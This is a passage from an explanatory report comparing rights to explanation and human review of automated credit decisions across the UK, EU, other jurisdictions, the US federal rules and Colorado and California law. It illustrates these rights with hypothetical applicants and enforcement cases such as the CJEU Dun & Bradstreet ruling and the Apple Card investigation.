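In the ICO's work on recruitment, many employers described their tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. That evidence comes from hiring, but automation bias can affect a lender's underwriters too. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, also mentions inconsistent practice on meaningful involvement.

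A British customer has no right to review under Article 22C if an underwriter plays a real part in the decision. The UK has no equivalent of the broader right to review in the EU's Consumer Credit Directive. If a clerk with real authority refuses Jonas a loan on the software's recommendation, he can demand a review in Germany but not under Article 22C in Britain.

### What the draft asks of a review

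The ICO uses "human involvement" for a person's part in the original decision and "human intervention" for the review that a customer requests afterwards. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), intervention must include a review that could change the decision. The reviewer should have access to the original facts, have suitable training, including on bias, and consider any new evidence from the customer. Marta's reviewer would need to see where the software got the rent figure and be able to accept proof that she lives with her parents.

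Marta can point to the rent only if she knows the lender counted it. The ICO therefore wants lenders to explain the individual decision, and a privacy notice that describes the system in general is not enough. For a loan, the customer might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified. When the lender announces the result, it should also explain how to challenge the decision.

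The lender must respond to a request without undue delay and within one month. If the request is complex or the customer has made several, the lender can take up to two more months, but it must tell her why within the first month. Even a response that meets the deadline might come too late for someone who needs the money to move house.

The ICO also expects lenders to monitor the results. If reviewers regularly change decisions, the system may have a fault. A low overturn rate is much weaker evidence that the system works, because reviewers with little authority or time will also change few decisions.

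### Complaints since June 2026

Since 19 June 2026, UK law has also given people a right to complain directly to a firm that they think has breached data protection law in handling their data. The 2025 Act created this right by inserting section 164A into the Data Protection Act 2018. The firm must make complaining easy, for example with an electronic form, and acknowledge the complaint within 30 days. It must also investigate and report the outcome without undue delay. A month before the right took effect, the ICO (2026) reminded businesses that they needed a complaints procedure.

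People have the right to complain whether or not software made the decision alone. If an underwriter with full authority had refused Marta because of the invented rent, she could still complain that the lender had used inaccurate data about her. But a successful complaint does not necessarily reopen the loan decision, so she should also ask for a review, and the lender should not treat her letter only as a complaint.

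If the firm's answer does not satisfy her, she can complain to the ICO, but it may not act on her complaint. Computer Weekly reported in *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) that critics had accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and had threatened legal action.

### Six other laws

Many privacy laws outside the EU and the UK regulate automated decisions, but not all of them provide for human review. The table compares section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy act, Article 21 of Switzerland's Federal Act on Data Protection, Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD), Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) and Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law.

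| Law | Trigger | Must a person do the review? | Must that person have power to change the result? | Time limit for the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, s. 12.1 | Any decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information | Yes, a member of staff must be available to hear the customer | Yes, the staff member must be in a position to review the decision | None in the section |
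| Switzerland, Art. 21 | Exclusively automated decision with a legal consequence or considerable adverse effect | Yes, if the customer asks | Not stated | None in the article |
| Brazil, Art. 20 | Solely automated decision that affects the person's interests, including credit profiling | No | No | None in the article |
| South Korea, Art. 37-2 | Fully automated decision with a significant effect on rights or duties | Only if the customer can validly refuse the decision, and the firm may drop the decision instead | Not stated | 30 days under the enforcement decree, extendable |
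| South Africa, s. 71 | Solely automated decision based on a profile, for example of creditworthiness, with legal or substantial effects | No, the customer may only make representations | No | None in the section |
| China, Art. 24 | Automated decision with a major effect on the person's rights and interests | Implied, because the person may refuse a decision made only by automated means | Not stated | None in the article |

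Quebec is the only one of the six to specify the reviewer's position in the statute. The customer must have the opportunity to submit observations to a member of staff "who is in a position to review the decision". A call centre employee who can only pass on a message does not qualify. The section has no threshold of significance, so it covers a small cut to a credit limit as well as a refused mortgage. But it does not expressly oblige the employee to reconsider the decision or reply to the customer. A firm that denies a customer this opportunity risks an administrative penalty of up to the greater of C$10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover.

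Brazil, by contrast, gives people an express right to review but does not require that a person carry it out. Article 20 of its data protection law, as passed in 2018, provided for review "by a natural person", but a provisional measure removed those words before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, but the president vetoed the clause, arguing that it would harm start-ups, interfere with credit risk analysis and reduce the supply of credit. Brazil's law on positive credit records also lets people ask a lender to review an exclusively automated decision, but it does not mention review by a person.

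A Brazilian lender can therefore argue that running the application again is a review. This would help Marta, whose result changes once the lender deletes the rent. It would not help an applicant whose data are correct but whose score leaves out something important, such as a new job that starts next week, because the same software with the same data will refuse him again.

South Korea's general privacy law also offers borrowers limited protection. Customers cannot refuse an automated decision based on consent, a contract or a legal provision, as most lending decisions are, but they can ask for an explanation and submit their views. Under separate rules for automated credit assessments in the Credit Information Act, customers can submit favourable information, have wrong data corrected and request a recalculation, which software can do.

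In Switzerland, a lender does not have to offer a review if the decision concerns a contract and grants the customer's request. An applicant who is refused a loan therefore keeps the right to a review, unless she explicitly consented to the automated decision, for example on the application form.

South Africa's POPIA has weak rules on reviewers, but it protects companies as well as individuals. A small firm refused credit because of an automated profile could therefore make representations in its own name. If Elena, the carpenter, borrowed through a limited company, she would have a clearer claim in South Africa than in Germany or the UK.

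## The United States: reasons by federal law, review by state law

If Marta had applied to a lender in Ohio, the lender would have had to tell her why it refused, and she could have disputed errors in her credit file, but she could not have forced it to reconsider. No federal law entitles a refused applicant to a human review, whether software or an underwriter made the decision. Many lenders do reconsider an application when the customer calls to ask, but they do so by choice and on their own terms.

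Some states are going further. Colorado's right to review starts on 1 January 2027, and firms must comply with California's rules on automated decisions from the same day.

### Reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for most of them. A lender must notify an applicant of "adverse action" and explain it, partly because an applicant who knows the real reason can more easily tell whether the lender discriminated.

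Under Regulation B, adverse action includes refusing to lend roughly the amount, or on roughly the terms, that the applicant requested. It also includes refusing a customer's application for a higher limit, closing a credit account, and making its terms worse. Closing an account because of inactivity or default does not count, and neither does a change that affects substantially all of a class of accounts. Marta's neighbour might therefore receive no ECOA notice if a bank cut the limits of a whole class of cards. ECOA covers only credit, so it does not help a customer whose bank has frozen an ordinary current account.

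The lender must send the notice within 30 days of receiving a completed application or, for an existing account, within 30 days of taking the action. It can state its reasons in the notice or tell the customer that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender must answer within 30 days. It must give its principal reasons and make them specific. It cannot simply say that she failed its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score.

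Regulation B includes a sample form with common reasons, one of which is "excessive obligations in relation to income". Marta's lender would probably choose that one. It correctly identifies the rule she failed but doesn't mention that her rent caused the failure, so she might conclude that she has to pay off her card.

In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the CFPB stated that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex for its staff to explain. In a second circular on the subject, in 2023, it added that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the sample form if that item does not reflect the actual reason. On that view, Marta's lender should probably mention the housing cost, though a court might accept the broader wording.

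The bureau has since retreated from much of its guidance and withdrew 67 documents in May 2025. Lenders must still give specific reasons, whether or not a circular is in force, because ECOA and Regulation B impose that duty and the circulars only interpreted it. The amendments to Regulation B that the CFPB proposed in November 2025 left the rules on notices unchanged. They dealt with claims about policies that are neutral on their face but harm a protected group, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

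ECOA covers business credit too, so Elena, the carpenter, would also learn why a lender refused her, although the rules on the form of the notice are looser for business borrowers. An applicant can sue a lender that breaches ECOA and win up to $10,000 in punitive damages on top of her losses. But a lender that gives accurate reasons on time has met the notice rules, even if those reasons show that its decision rested on a mistake.

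### Disputing data under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates credit bureaus and the firms that use their reports. A lender that refuses an applicant even partly because of a credit report must name the bureau and disclose the score it used, along with the main factors that lowered it. It must also tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request a free copy of the report, that she can dispute anything inaccurate in it, and that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it.

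If an applicant disputes an entry in her credit report, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify. At her request, it must also notify lenders that received the report in the previous six months, but those lenders do not have to reopen their decisions.

Suppose Jonas's report contains a debt that belongs to another man with the same name. The FCRA works reasonably well for him, because the bureau deletes the debt and he can apply again, although a new application usually adds another inquiry to his file. The FCRA does nothing for Marta, because her credit report is accurate and the false rent exists only in the lender's calculation, which a credit bureau has no power to correct.

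### Colorado's Act

In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI in important decisions, but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026). It is usually called the ADMT Act, after "automated decision-making technology", and applies only to decisions that firms make on or after 1 January 2027.

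The Act covers technology that processes personal data to produce a score, recommendation, classification or similar output that a firm uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. It excludes calculators, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. A lender's argument that the software applying its payment-to-income ceiling is just a calculator seems weak if that software also fills in a missing rent figure and then classifies the applicant as failing.

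The decision must concern one of seven areas, including "a financial or lending service". It must also have an adverse outcome, which the Act defines in two ways. The first is a decision that denies, ends, or materially reduces or restricts the customer's access to a service, such as a refused loan or a large cut in a credit limit. The second is worse prices or terms, but only if they are reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny her access compared with similar customers. An interest rate half a point above the advertised one would probably not qualify, but one that makes the loan unaffordable would.

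Finally, the technology must "materially influence" the decision. Its output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. Trivial and clerical uses do not count. *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, notes that having a person look at each output before deciding does not by itself exempt a lender. In this respect the Act is closer to the EU's Consumer Credit Directive than to Article 22 of the GDPR.

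The lender must tell a customer who meets these conditions how to request her personal data and have factual errors corrected, although it need not correct opinions, predictions or scores. It must also offer her "meaningful human review and reconsideration" of the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Colorado law defines this review more closely than EU or British law defines human intervention. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the available relevant primary evidence without defaulting to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it, but the lender does not have to provide source code or model weights.

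A reviewer often cannot find out these things when the lender bought its model from another firm. The Act therefore requires developers to give lenders a description of the model's intended uses and known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for human review. A bank that builds a model only for its own use is not a developer under the Act, but its reviewers need the same information.

Before the decision, the lender must give a clear notice that it uses the technology. Within 30 days after an adverse outcome, it must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and explain the customer's rights. A lender can put all this into the notice it already sends under ECOA and the FCRA, but it must add to that notice because the federal version does not mention human review. The lender must also keep records of its compliance for at least three years.

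### Fraud controls and enforcement

The Act does not treat activities relating to fraud prevention, money-laundering controls or sanctions compliance as consequential decisions, the category that triggers the customer's rights. If a bank's software blocks an account over a suspicious payment, the customer has no right to review under the Act, however serious the effect. Under the Act, a lender also need not disclose anything that would compromise these controls.

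The boundary is less clear when a lender feeds a fraud score into its credit model. If the lender refuses someone mainly because of her debts and income, the refusal probably does not count as fraud prevention just because the fraud score made a small contribution. A lender that wants to rely on the exclusion should therefore record which system led to the refusal.

The Act gives banks no general exemption. It treats insurers covered by a separate Colorado insurance law as compliant in their insurance business, but lenders get only the concession on duplicate notices. The Act defines "consumer" broadly enough to include anyone whose access or eligibility in Colorado a firm evaluates in such a decision. Elena could use that definition to claim a review of a refused business loan, a right the EU's Consumer Credit Directive would not give her.

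Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and it creates no new right for customers to sue. If he believes that a firm can fix a violation, he must notify the firm and give it 60 days to do so before taking action. He can skip this step if the firm violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly, and the requirement ends on 1 January 2030. The legislature gave his department $46,190 to implement the Act in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post. That is very little for a law that covers jobs, housing, insurance and schools as well as credit.

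From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions he has filed and how many cure periods he has offered. A customer whose lender ignores her request can still complain to the attorney general, and she keeps any rights she has under other laws, including ECOA.

### The rules of November 2026

The Act left much of the detail to the attorney general, Phil Weiser, whose department published draft rules on 11 August 2026. The department received more than sixty comments by early September and issued a revised draft on 6 October, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). It adopted the final text on 19 November (National Law Review, 2026). Before the rules become final, the attorney general has to issue a formal opinion on them, and the department has to file the rules and the opinion with the Secretary of State. The rules become final 20 days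 after publication.

The hardest question was how to prove material influence when a person's judgment and a score both supported refusal. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), under the August draft the department would presume material influence if the outcome was consistent with the output and either the decision-maker had reviewed the output or software had used it to filter what the decision-maker saw. The October draft also required the decision to match the output, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

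The adopted rule seems to go further. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article on recruitment, quotes it as covering a score, rank, classification or recommendation that the firm reviewed "before or during the decision-making process". A match no longer appears as a condition, but a firm can use a decision that departed from the output as one kind of evidence to rebut the presumption.

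The other kinds of evidence concern the person who made the decision. She should have independently analyzed substantial information other than the output, with enough time and authority to do so and expertise in the subject. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's score. The presumption still applies to him, but he can probably rebut it with evidence of his review.

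If the clerk who signed Jonas's refusal saw the software's recommendation, the lender has to assume that the Act applies unless it can prove what else she examined and how long she had. Under the GDPR, the lender should also document her role, but the regulation contains no such presumption. If software refuses Jonas without any clerk, the lender has no independent human judgement to point to.

A lender could try to keep its underwriters outside the Act by hiding the score until they have reached their own view. This would reduce automation bias, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) warns that an output can also bring a decision under the Act if the firm uses it to filter or narrow the information considered. The underwriter would therefore have to see the applications that the software would have screened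 out, and the lender would save little by using it.

### How the review must work

From the time a customer asks for a review, the lender must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days, as Staney reports from the adopted text. If the customer asks for more information about the technology, the lender has 15 days to answer. The August draft already included the 10-day and 45-day limits, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

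The adopted rules also state that AI "may not assist" in the review. This is a practical difficulty in a case like Marta's, because a reviewer can work out her payments without the rent by hand, but the lender may also need a model score before it can lend. The safest arrangement is probably to treat the new run as a fresh decision after a data correction, and to have the reviewer reach and record his own conclusion separately. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some commenters at the 26 October hearing asked for more flexibility on rerunning decisions.

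The August draft contained two further protections, which a lender should check against the published version before it designs its procedure. The reviewer had to be independent where feasible, and the lender had to suspend the adverse outcome during the review where possible. Suspension would do little for an applicant refused a loan, who has not received any money. For a customer whose credit line the lender has cut, it could restore the old limit for up to 45 days, which might expose the lender to further losses if the cut was justified.

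The rules also help clarify when a review is "commercially reasonable". The National Law Review lists the relevant factors as the potential harm to the consumer, the review's cost and technical feasibility, and the availability of qualified staff. A lender that declines a review on these grounds must support its decision with specific evidence.

A lender cannot safely adopt a policy of refusing reviews on the ground that they are generally expensive. It would need to show why a particular review, or a narrow type of review, costs too much for what is at stake. That is much easier to show for a declined $60 purchase than for a car loan the customer needs to get to work. A shortage of trained reviewers is a doubtful excuse if the lender caused it by not hiring any, though the attorney general has not yet tested that point in an enforcement case.

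### What lenders objected to

Lenders' first complaint was about time. The American Financial Services Association, which represents consumer lenders, argued in September that a review function needs qualified staff, training, access to evidence and tracking, and that nobody can responsibly build one in weeks. It asked for nine to twelve months without enforcement after the final rules (AFSA, 2026). Lenders had 43 days between the adoption of the rules and the Act's start date. They had known since May that the Act required human review, but they had not known the deadlines or what evidence the state would want.

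The state kept the start date but offered lenient enforcement at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the department had promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". He objected that this statement binds nobody and leaves the key words undefined, and he asked for at least twelve months after publication or a written commitment in the rules themselves. His criticism is fair as a matter of law, but a lender that makes an honest attempt to run reviews in January also has the 60-day cure period, which the Act guarantees for most first violations that a firm can correct.

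The cost of reviews depends mainly on how many customers ask for one, and Colorado has no experience from which to estimate that number. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications a month and each review takes 40 minutes. If 3 percent of the applicants ask, the lender needs 200 hours a month, or little more than one full-time reviewer. If 20 percent ask, it needs more than 1,300 hours, or eight or nine reviewers. Crenshaw complained that the department had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs, and without one neither side could say which figure is closer. The state addresses volume through the commercial reasonableness test, which lets a lender cite the cost of reviews but requires it to support the claim with evidence.

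Another objection, which AFSA raised in July, was that federal consumer finance law already covers the processes in question. This objection has some force for notices, and the Act partly accommodates it by allowing a combined notice. At the October hearing, financial firms still worried that the two sets of requirements might conflict. The objection fails for reviews, because neither ECOA nor the FCRA requires one.

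Reviews also carry a fair-lending risk. If reviewers make exceptions more readily for some groups of applicants than for others, the lender may violate ECOA, and complying with the ADMT Act is not a defence. The Act's requirements for training and primary evidence should reduce that risk but do not remove it. A lender would need to compare its review results across groups to detect such differences.

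The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA (2026)) also wanted the department to narrow the rules' scope by excluding loan servicing and debt collection, and by making clear that lending is not a "basic human need" under a draft presumption about when a review is commercially reasonable. The adopted rules expressly include servicing and collection, so they cover automated decisions about existing accounts, as PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* notes. A borrower in arrears who is refused a repayment plan by software may now be able to request human review.

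The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) wanted a higher threshold for material influence, closer to California's. The department had little room to agree because the legislature had already provided that any factor above the minimal can count, so the rules could only establish how a firm proves its case.

### The xAI lawsuit

For the moment, nobody can enforce the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, is challenging it in the federal district court for Colorado in *xAI v. Weiser*. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act and, if necessary, amend its own complaint. Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 December 2026. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion,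 though the law firm notes that xAI might not file one.

The order restricts enforcement but does not postpone the Act, which still takes effect on 1 January. A lender that ignores the Act until the court rules is counting on xAI to win and on the attorney general not to pursue violations from that period. Customers cannot sue under the Act, so if a lender refuses a review in January, nobody can compel it to provide one until the order lapses.

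### California's human appeal option

California's rules come from its general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, and cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the thresholds in California and Colorado as vastly different. The decision to refuse Jonas credit would fall outside the California rules because the clerk who read his file sometimes disagrees with the software, but in Colorado the lender would still have to rebut a presumption.

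A firm that uses such technology for a significant decision, which includes granting or denying a loan, must normally let people opt out of it unless the firm offers a human appeal instead. The reviewer must understand the output, consider what the customer submits and have authority to overturn the result. A lender will usually prefer the appeal, because it can keep its automated process for everyone and pay for human review only when someone objects.

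This choice does not arise in most consumer lending. The California Consumer Privacy Act exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which regulates how financial institutions handle the data of people who seek financial products for personal or household use. It also exempts much of what the FCRA regulates, including lenders' use of credit reports. These exemptions cover almost everything in Marta's application, so a California lender could refuse her by software alone without having to offer her an opt-out or an appeal.

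Elena might do better, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act does not cover data from an application for business credit, and California's privacy law also protects residents in their business dealings. If the lender is large enough to be covered by the California law and software alone refused her loan for the new machine, she could have a right to an opt-out or an appeal, at least for the data that did not come from her credit report.

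Colorado's Act applies to several types of data that the California rules exempt (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). A lender operating in both states will therefore need a review procedure for its Colorado consumers. It could extend that procedure to California at little extra cost, although California law would rarely require it.

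## Telling the customer and receiving the request

Almost every right to review described so far depends on the customer asking for it. If a lender refuses Jonas a loan without mentioning the right, he will probably never ask for a review. If it mentions the right but gives no reasons, he can only say that he disagrees. According to the *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the annual report of Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), applicants can use their rights to human review and to contest a decision only once they know which factors decided their case.

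### What belongs in the refusal notice

The notice should state what the software did in this case. It may have refused Jonas by itself, recommended a refusal to an employee who then decided, or supplied a credit bureau's score. A line in a privacy policy that the lender "may use automated systems" covers all three, so Jonas cannot tell from it which rights he has. He may not even know that anyone scored him. According to datenschutz notizen, the Austrian privacy group noyb claims that people often do not realise that firms use their data for credit scoring.

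The lender then has to give reasons, so it must know which stage of its process refused the application. Marta's application exceeded the ceiling on payments and was refused before any model ran. The factors that most affected her score would not explain that refusal. The lender's system therefore needs to record the rule or cut-off that stopped each application.

Finally, the lender should explain in the notice how to ask for a review and state that the reviewer will be a person who can change the decision. A link or telephone number in the notice works better than a general contact page. The lender should also invite the customer to send new information, because many people assume that they may only point out errors.

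### How lenders produce reasons

A scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up, so a lender can work out how many points an applicant lost on each factor. The result depends on the comparison the lender chooses. In an invented example, Jonas asks for €2,000 from a lender that approves applicants who score at least 480, and he scores 420.

| Factor | Jonas's points | Maximum | Points lost against the maximum | Average of applicants just above the cut-off | Points lost against that average |
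|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 195 | 250 | 55 | 200 | 5 |
| Share of card limit in use | 85 | 160 | 75 | 130 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 90 | 180 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Recent credit applications | 50 | 70 | 20 | 55 | 5 |
| Total | 420 | 660 | 240 | 485 | 65 |

Jonas's main problem is his credit card if his score is compared with those of people who narrowly passed, and his short credit history if it is compared with the maximum. Both calculations are correct, but the first is more useful to him because nearly everyone loses many points on length of history, including people who get the loan.

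The lender matches the factors that lost the applicant the most points to reason codes, which are standard phrases for each factor. In the United States, the official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders measure these losses against applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, or against all applicants, and it allows other methods. It also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

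A machine-learning model often has no fixed points to compare, because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Heavy card use may matter little for someone with twenty years of credit history but a lot for someone with two. Lenders therefore use attribution methods, which divide the difference between an applicant's result and a reference result among the factors. A common method uses Shapley values, from game theory.

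Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a default probability of 10 percent. If only card use is changed to match Jonas's, the probability is 16 percent. With only his short history, it is 12 percent, and with both it is 30 percent. If the software changes card use first, card use adds 6 percentage points and the short history adds 14. In the opposite order, the history adds 2 points and card use adds 18. Averaging the two orders gives 12 points for card use and 8 for history, which add up to the 20-point difference between Jonas and the typical applicant.

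Twenty factors can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so software samples the possible orders or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model. If several factors measure nearly the same thing, such as total debt and card debt, the method may split the effect between them so that none appears among the main reasons. Lenders can avoid this by grouping related factors before ranking them.

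A counterfactual statement describes a change that would have led to a different decision. If the lender refuses applicants above 20 percent, it could tell Jonas that it would have approved him with typical card use, because his probability would then have been 12 percent. It could also tell him that a longer credit history alone would have been enough, because it would have lowered his probability to 16 percent. The Shapley values don't show either of these facts. Most refused applicants have many possible counterfactuals, however, and the lender chooses which to send. It could choose a true one that the applicant can neither act on nor dispute, such as needing ten more years of credit history.

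### A true reason that Jonas cannot challenge

Suppose the lender with the scorecard sends Jonas its main reason code, "Balances too high in relation to credit limits". He owes €1,800 on his card, which seems a lot to him, so he accepts the refusal.

The lender had calculated that Jonas was using 90 percent of his credit limit, because the credit bureau's record showed a limit of €2,000. His bank had raised it to €4,000 in the spring, so he was using 45 percent. The scorecard gives 85 points to people who use more than 80 percent of their limit and 150 to those who use less than half. With the correct limit, he would have scored 485 and received the loan.

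The reason code was accurate, since card use did cost him the loan. It was also specific enough to satisfy many compliance checks. But it left out the figure that was wrong, and only Jonas could have recognised the mistake. A better notice would be something like this:

> Our software refused your application for a €2,000 loan. No employee took part in the decision. You scored 420, and we approve applications that score 480 or more. You lost the most points because a credit bureau's record of 30 November shows that you owe €1,800 on a card with a limit of €2,000. If you had been using less than half of your limit, we would have approved the loan. If this record is wrong, or if there is anything else we should know, you can ask for a review by an employee who can change the decision. You can reply to this message or call us, and send any documents that may help.

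A real notice would also name the bureau and include anything else local law requires. The counterfactual sentence alone might have been enough here, because Jonas knows he uses less than half of his limit.

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU ruled on how much a firm must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was in fact good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

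An Austrian court found in a final decision that the bureau had breached the GDPR by not giving CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least by not adequately explaining why it could not. CK tried to have that decision enforced, but the administrative court in Vienna was unsure what the bureau had to give her. It referred the question to the CJEU in February 2022 and received an answer on 27 February 2025.

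According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles that it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A general account of how credit scoring works would therefore not be enough. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that a firm could explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

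A firm does not have to disclose its full algorithm. Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* highlights a passage under which a firm should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind the decision. Sending the customer a formula does not meet this duty. The Court also rejected a detailed description of every step in the process as a way to meet it, according to a summary by CDBF, the centre for banking and financial law in Geneva.

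Under this standard, a lender does not have to send Jonas the whole scorecard. The table of his points would probably be more than he needs. The reason code alone would probably be too little, because it would not show him what the lender had recorded about his card. The Court did not prescribe a method, so lenders may explain a decision with points, attributions or counterfactuals, as long as the customer can follow the explanation.

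The ruling also limits what firms can withhold as trade secrets. A firm that wants to protect its own secrets or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act did so, and datenschutz notizen describes it as unlawful under EU law after the judgment.

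A lender that intends to claim secrecy should prepare an explanation for the customer and a separate file for the authority that contains the weights. The customer may still have to wait while the authority decides, and the decision would come too late for someone who needs the loan next week. A lender therefore has good reason to explain the data and main factors without disputing the disclosure of every weight.

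The CJEU was interpreting the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, which a customer has to invoke, not deciding what a refusal notice must contain. A lender may also argue that the ruling does not apply where an employee had real influence on the decision, but in consumer lending the directive's separate right to an explanation makes that argument much less useful.

### Fines in Berlin and Hamburg

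Two German authorities have fined financial firms for failing to explain automated refusals of credit cards. In Berlin, a bank asked an applicant for his personal details, income and occupation, combined them with data from outside sources, and refused him by algorithm without giving a particular reason. He had a good SCHUFA score and a high regular income, so he asked for an explanation. The bank described its scoring only in general terms and would not say why it considered him a poor risk, according to BlnBDI's *Jahresbericht 2023*, the annual report of the Berlin data protection authority.

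The authority announced a fine of €300,000 on 31 May 2023, in a press release titled *Computer sagt Nein* (2023), or "computer says no". It concluded that the applicant could not meaningfully contest the refusal without reasons specific to his case. In setting the fine, it considered the bank's high turnover and the bank's deliberate design of its application and information process. It reduced the fine because the bank had admitted the breach, had already changed its procedures and had promised further improvements. The bank accepted the penalty.

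In the Hamburg case, an unnamed financial company automatically refused online applications from several people whose credit standing was also good. Its replies were too general for them to understand why. The authority fined the company €492,000, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), published on 30 September. That was nearly two thirds of the roughly €775,000 in data protection fines the authority had imposed so far that year. It reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated, and the company accepted it.

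During the proceedings, the company and the authority worked out wording that would make refusals understandable while protecting the company's legitimate secrets. At least for credit cards, this weakens the common objection that lenders cannot explain their models without revealing them. The authority also expects firms to keep enough staff and resources to explain individual cases.

The authorities differ slightly on when customers should receive reasons. Under Hamburg's report, a firm must explain its general criteria when it collects the data, and the decisive factors in an individual case on request. Berlin's report concludes more broadly that a bank must tell customers the decisive reasons for an automated refusal, and does not mention a request. A lender that puts the individual reasons in the notice satisfies both readings and saves the customer from waiting for an explanation before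 she can ask for a review.

Neither authority reported whether the applicants eventually received their cards. The authorities fined the firms for failing to explain the refusals, not for refusing the applications, and a fine does not reopen an application. Both firms accepted their penalties, so no court examined the authorities' reasoning.

### The Apple Card

US lenders must explain a refusal of credit, but applicants who received an unexpectedly low limit on the Apple Card had no right to an explanation. Goldman Sachs launched the card with Apple in August 2019 and made the lending decisions. In November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said there was a similar gap between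 his limit and his wife's, and that it was "Hard to get to a human for a correction", PaymentsJournal reported.

According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms. After the complaints became public, the bank reviewed the files of both wives and raised their limits to match their husbands' within days. It also dropped the waiting period. The department concluded that the bank could have reviewed terms sooner than its policy allowed.

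The department, which regulates banks in the state, analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, but it did find deficiencies in customer service and transparency. When it asked about individual complainants, the bank could identify the factors behind every decision, such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments, but its customers did not have this information.

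It is therefore hard to tell whether the two wives' original limits were mistakes. The department found that many couples wrongly believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms, and that spouses often had different credit histories. The bank may have raised the limits because a reviewer judged them too low, or because the complaints were embarrassing. An explanation at the start might have kept some customers from suspecting discrimination, and would have given the others specific reasons to challenge.

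The report recorded no fine. The bank and Apple added an explanation of credit terms to the card's website and in June 2020 started Path to Apple Card, a programme that gives some refused applicants instructions, such as to reduce their debts. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by March 2021, and nearly 5,000 of them had been approved. But applicants in the programme have to change their finances, and the bank does not reconsider the original refusal, so it would not have helped Jonas, whose finances were already good enough.

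### Receiving the request

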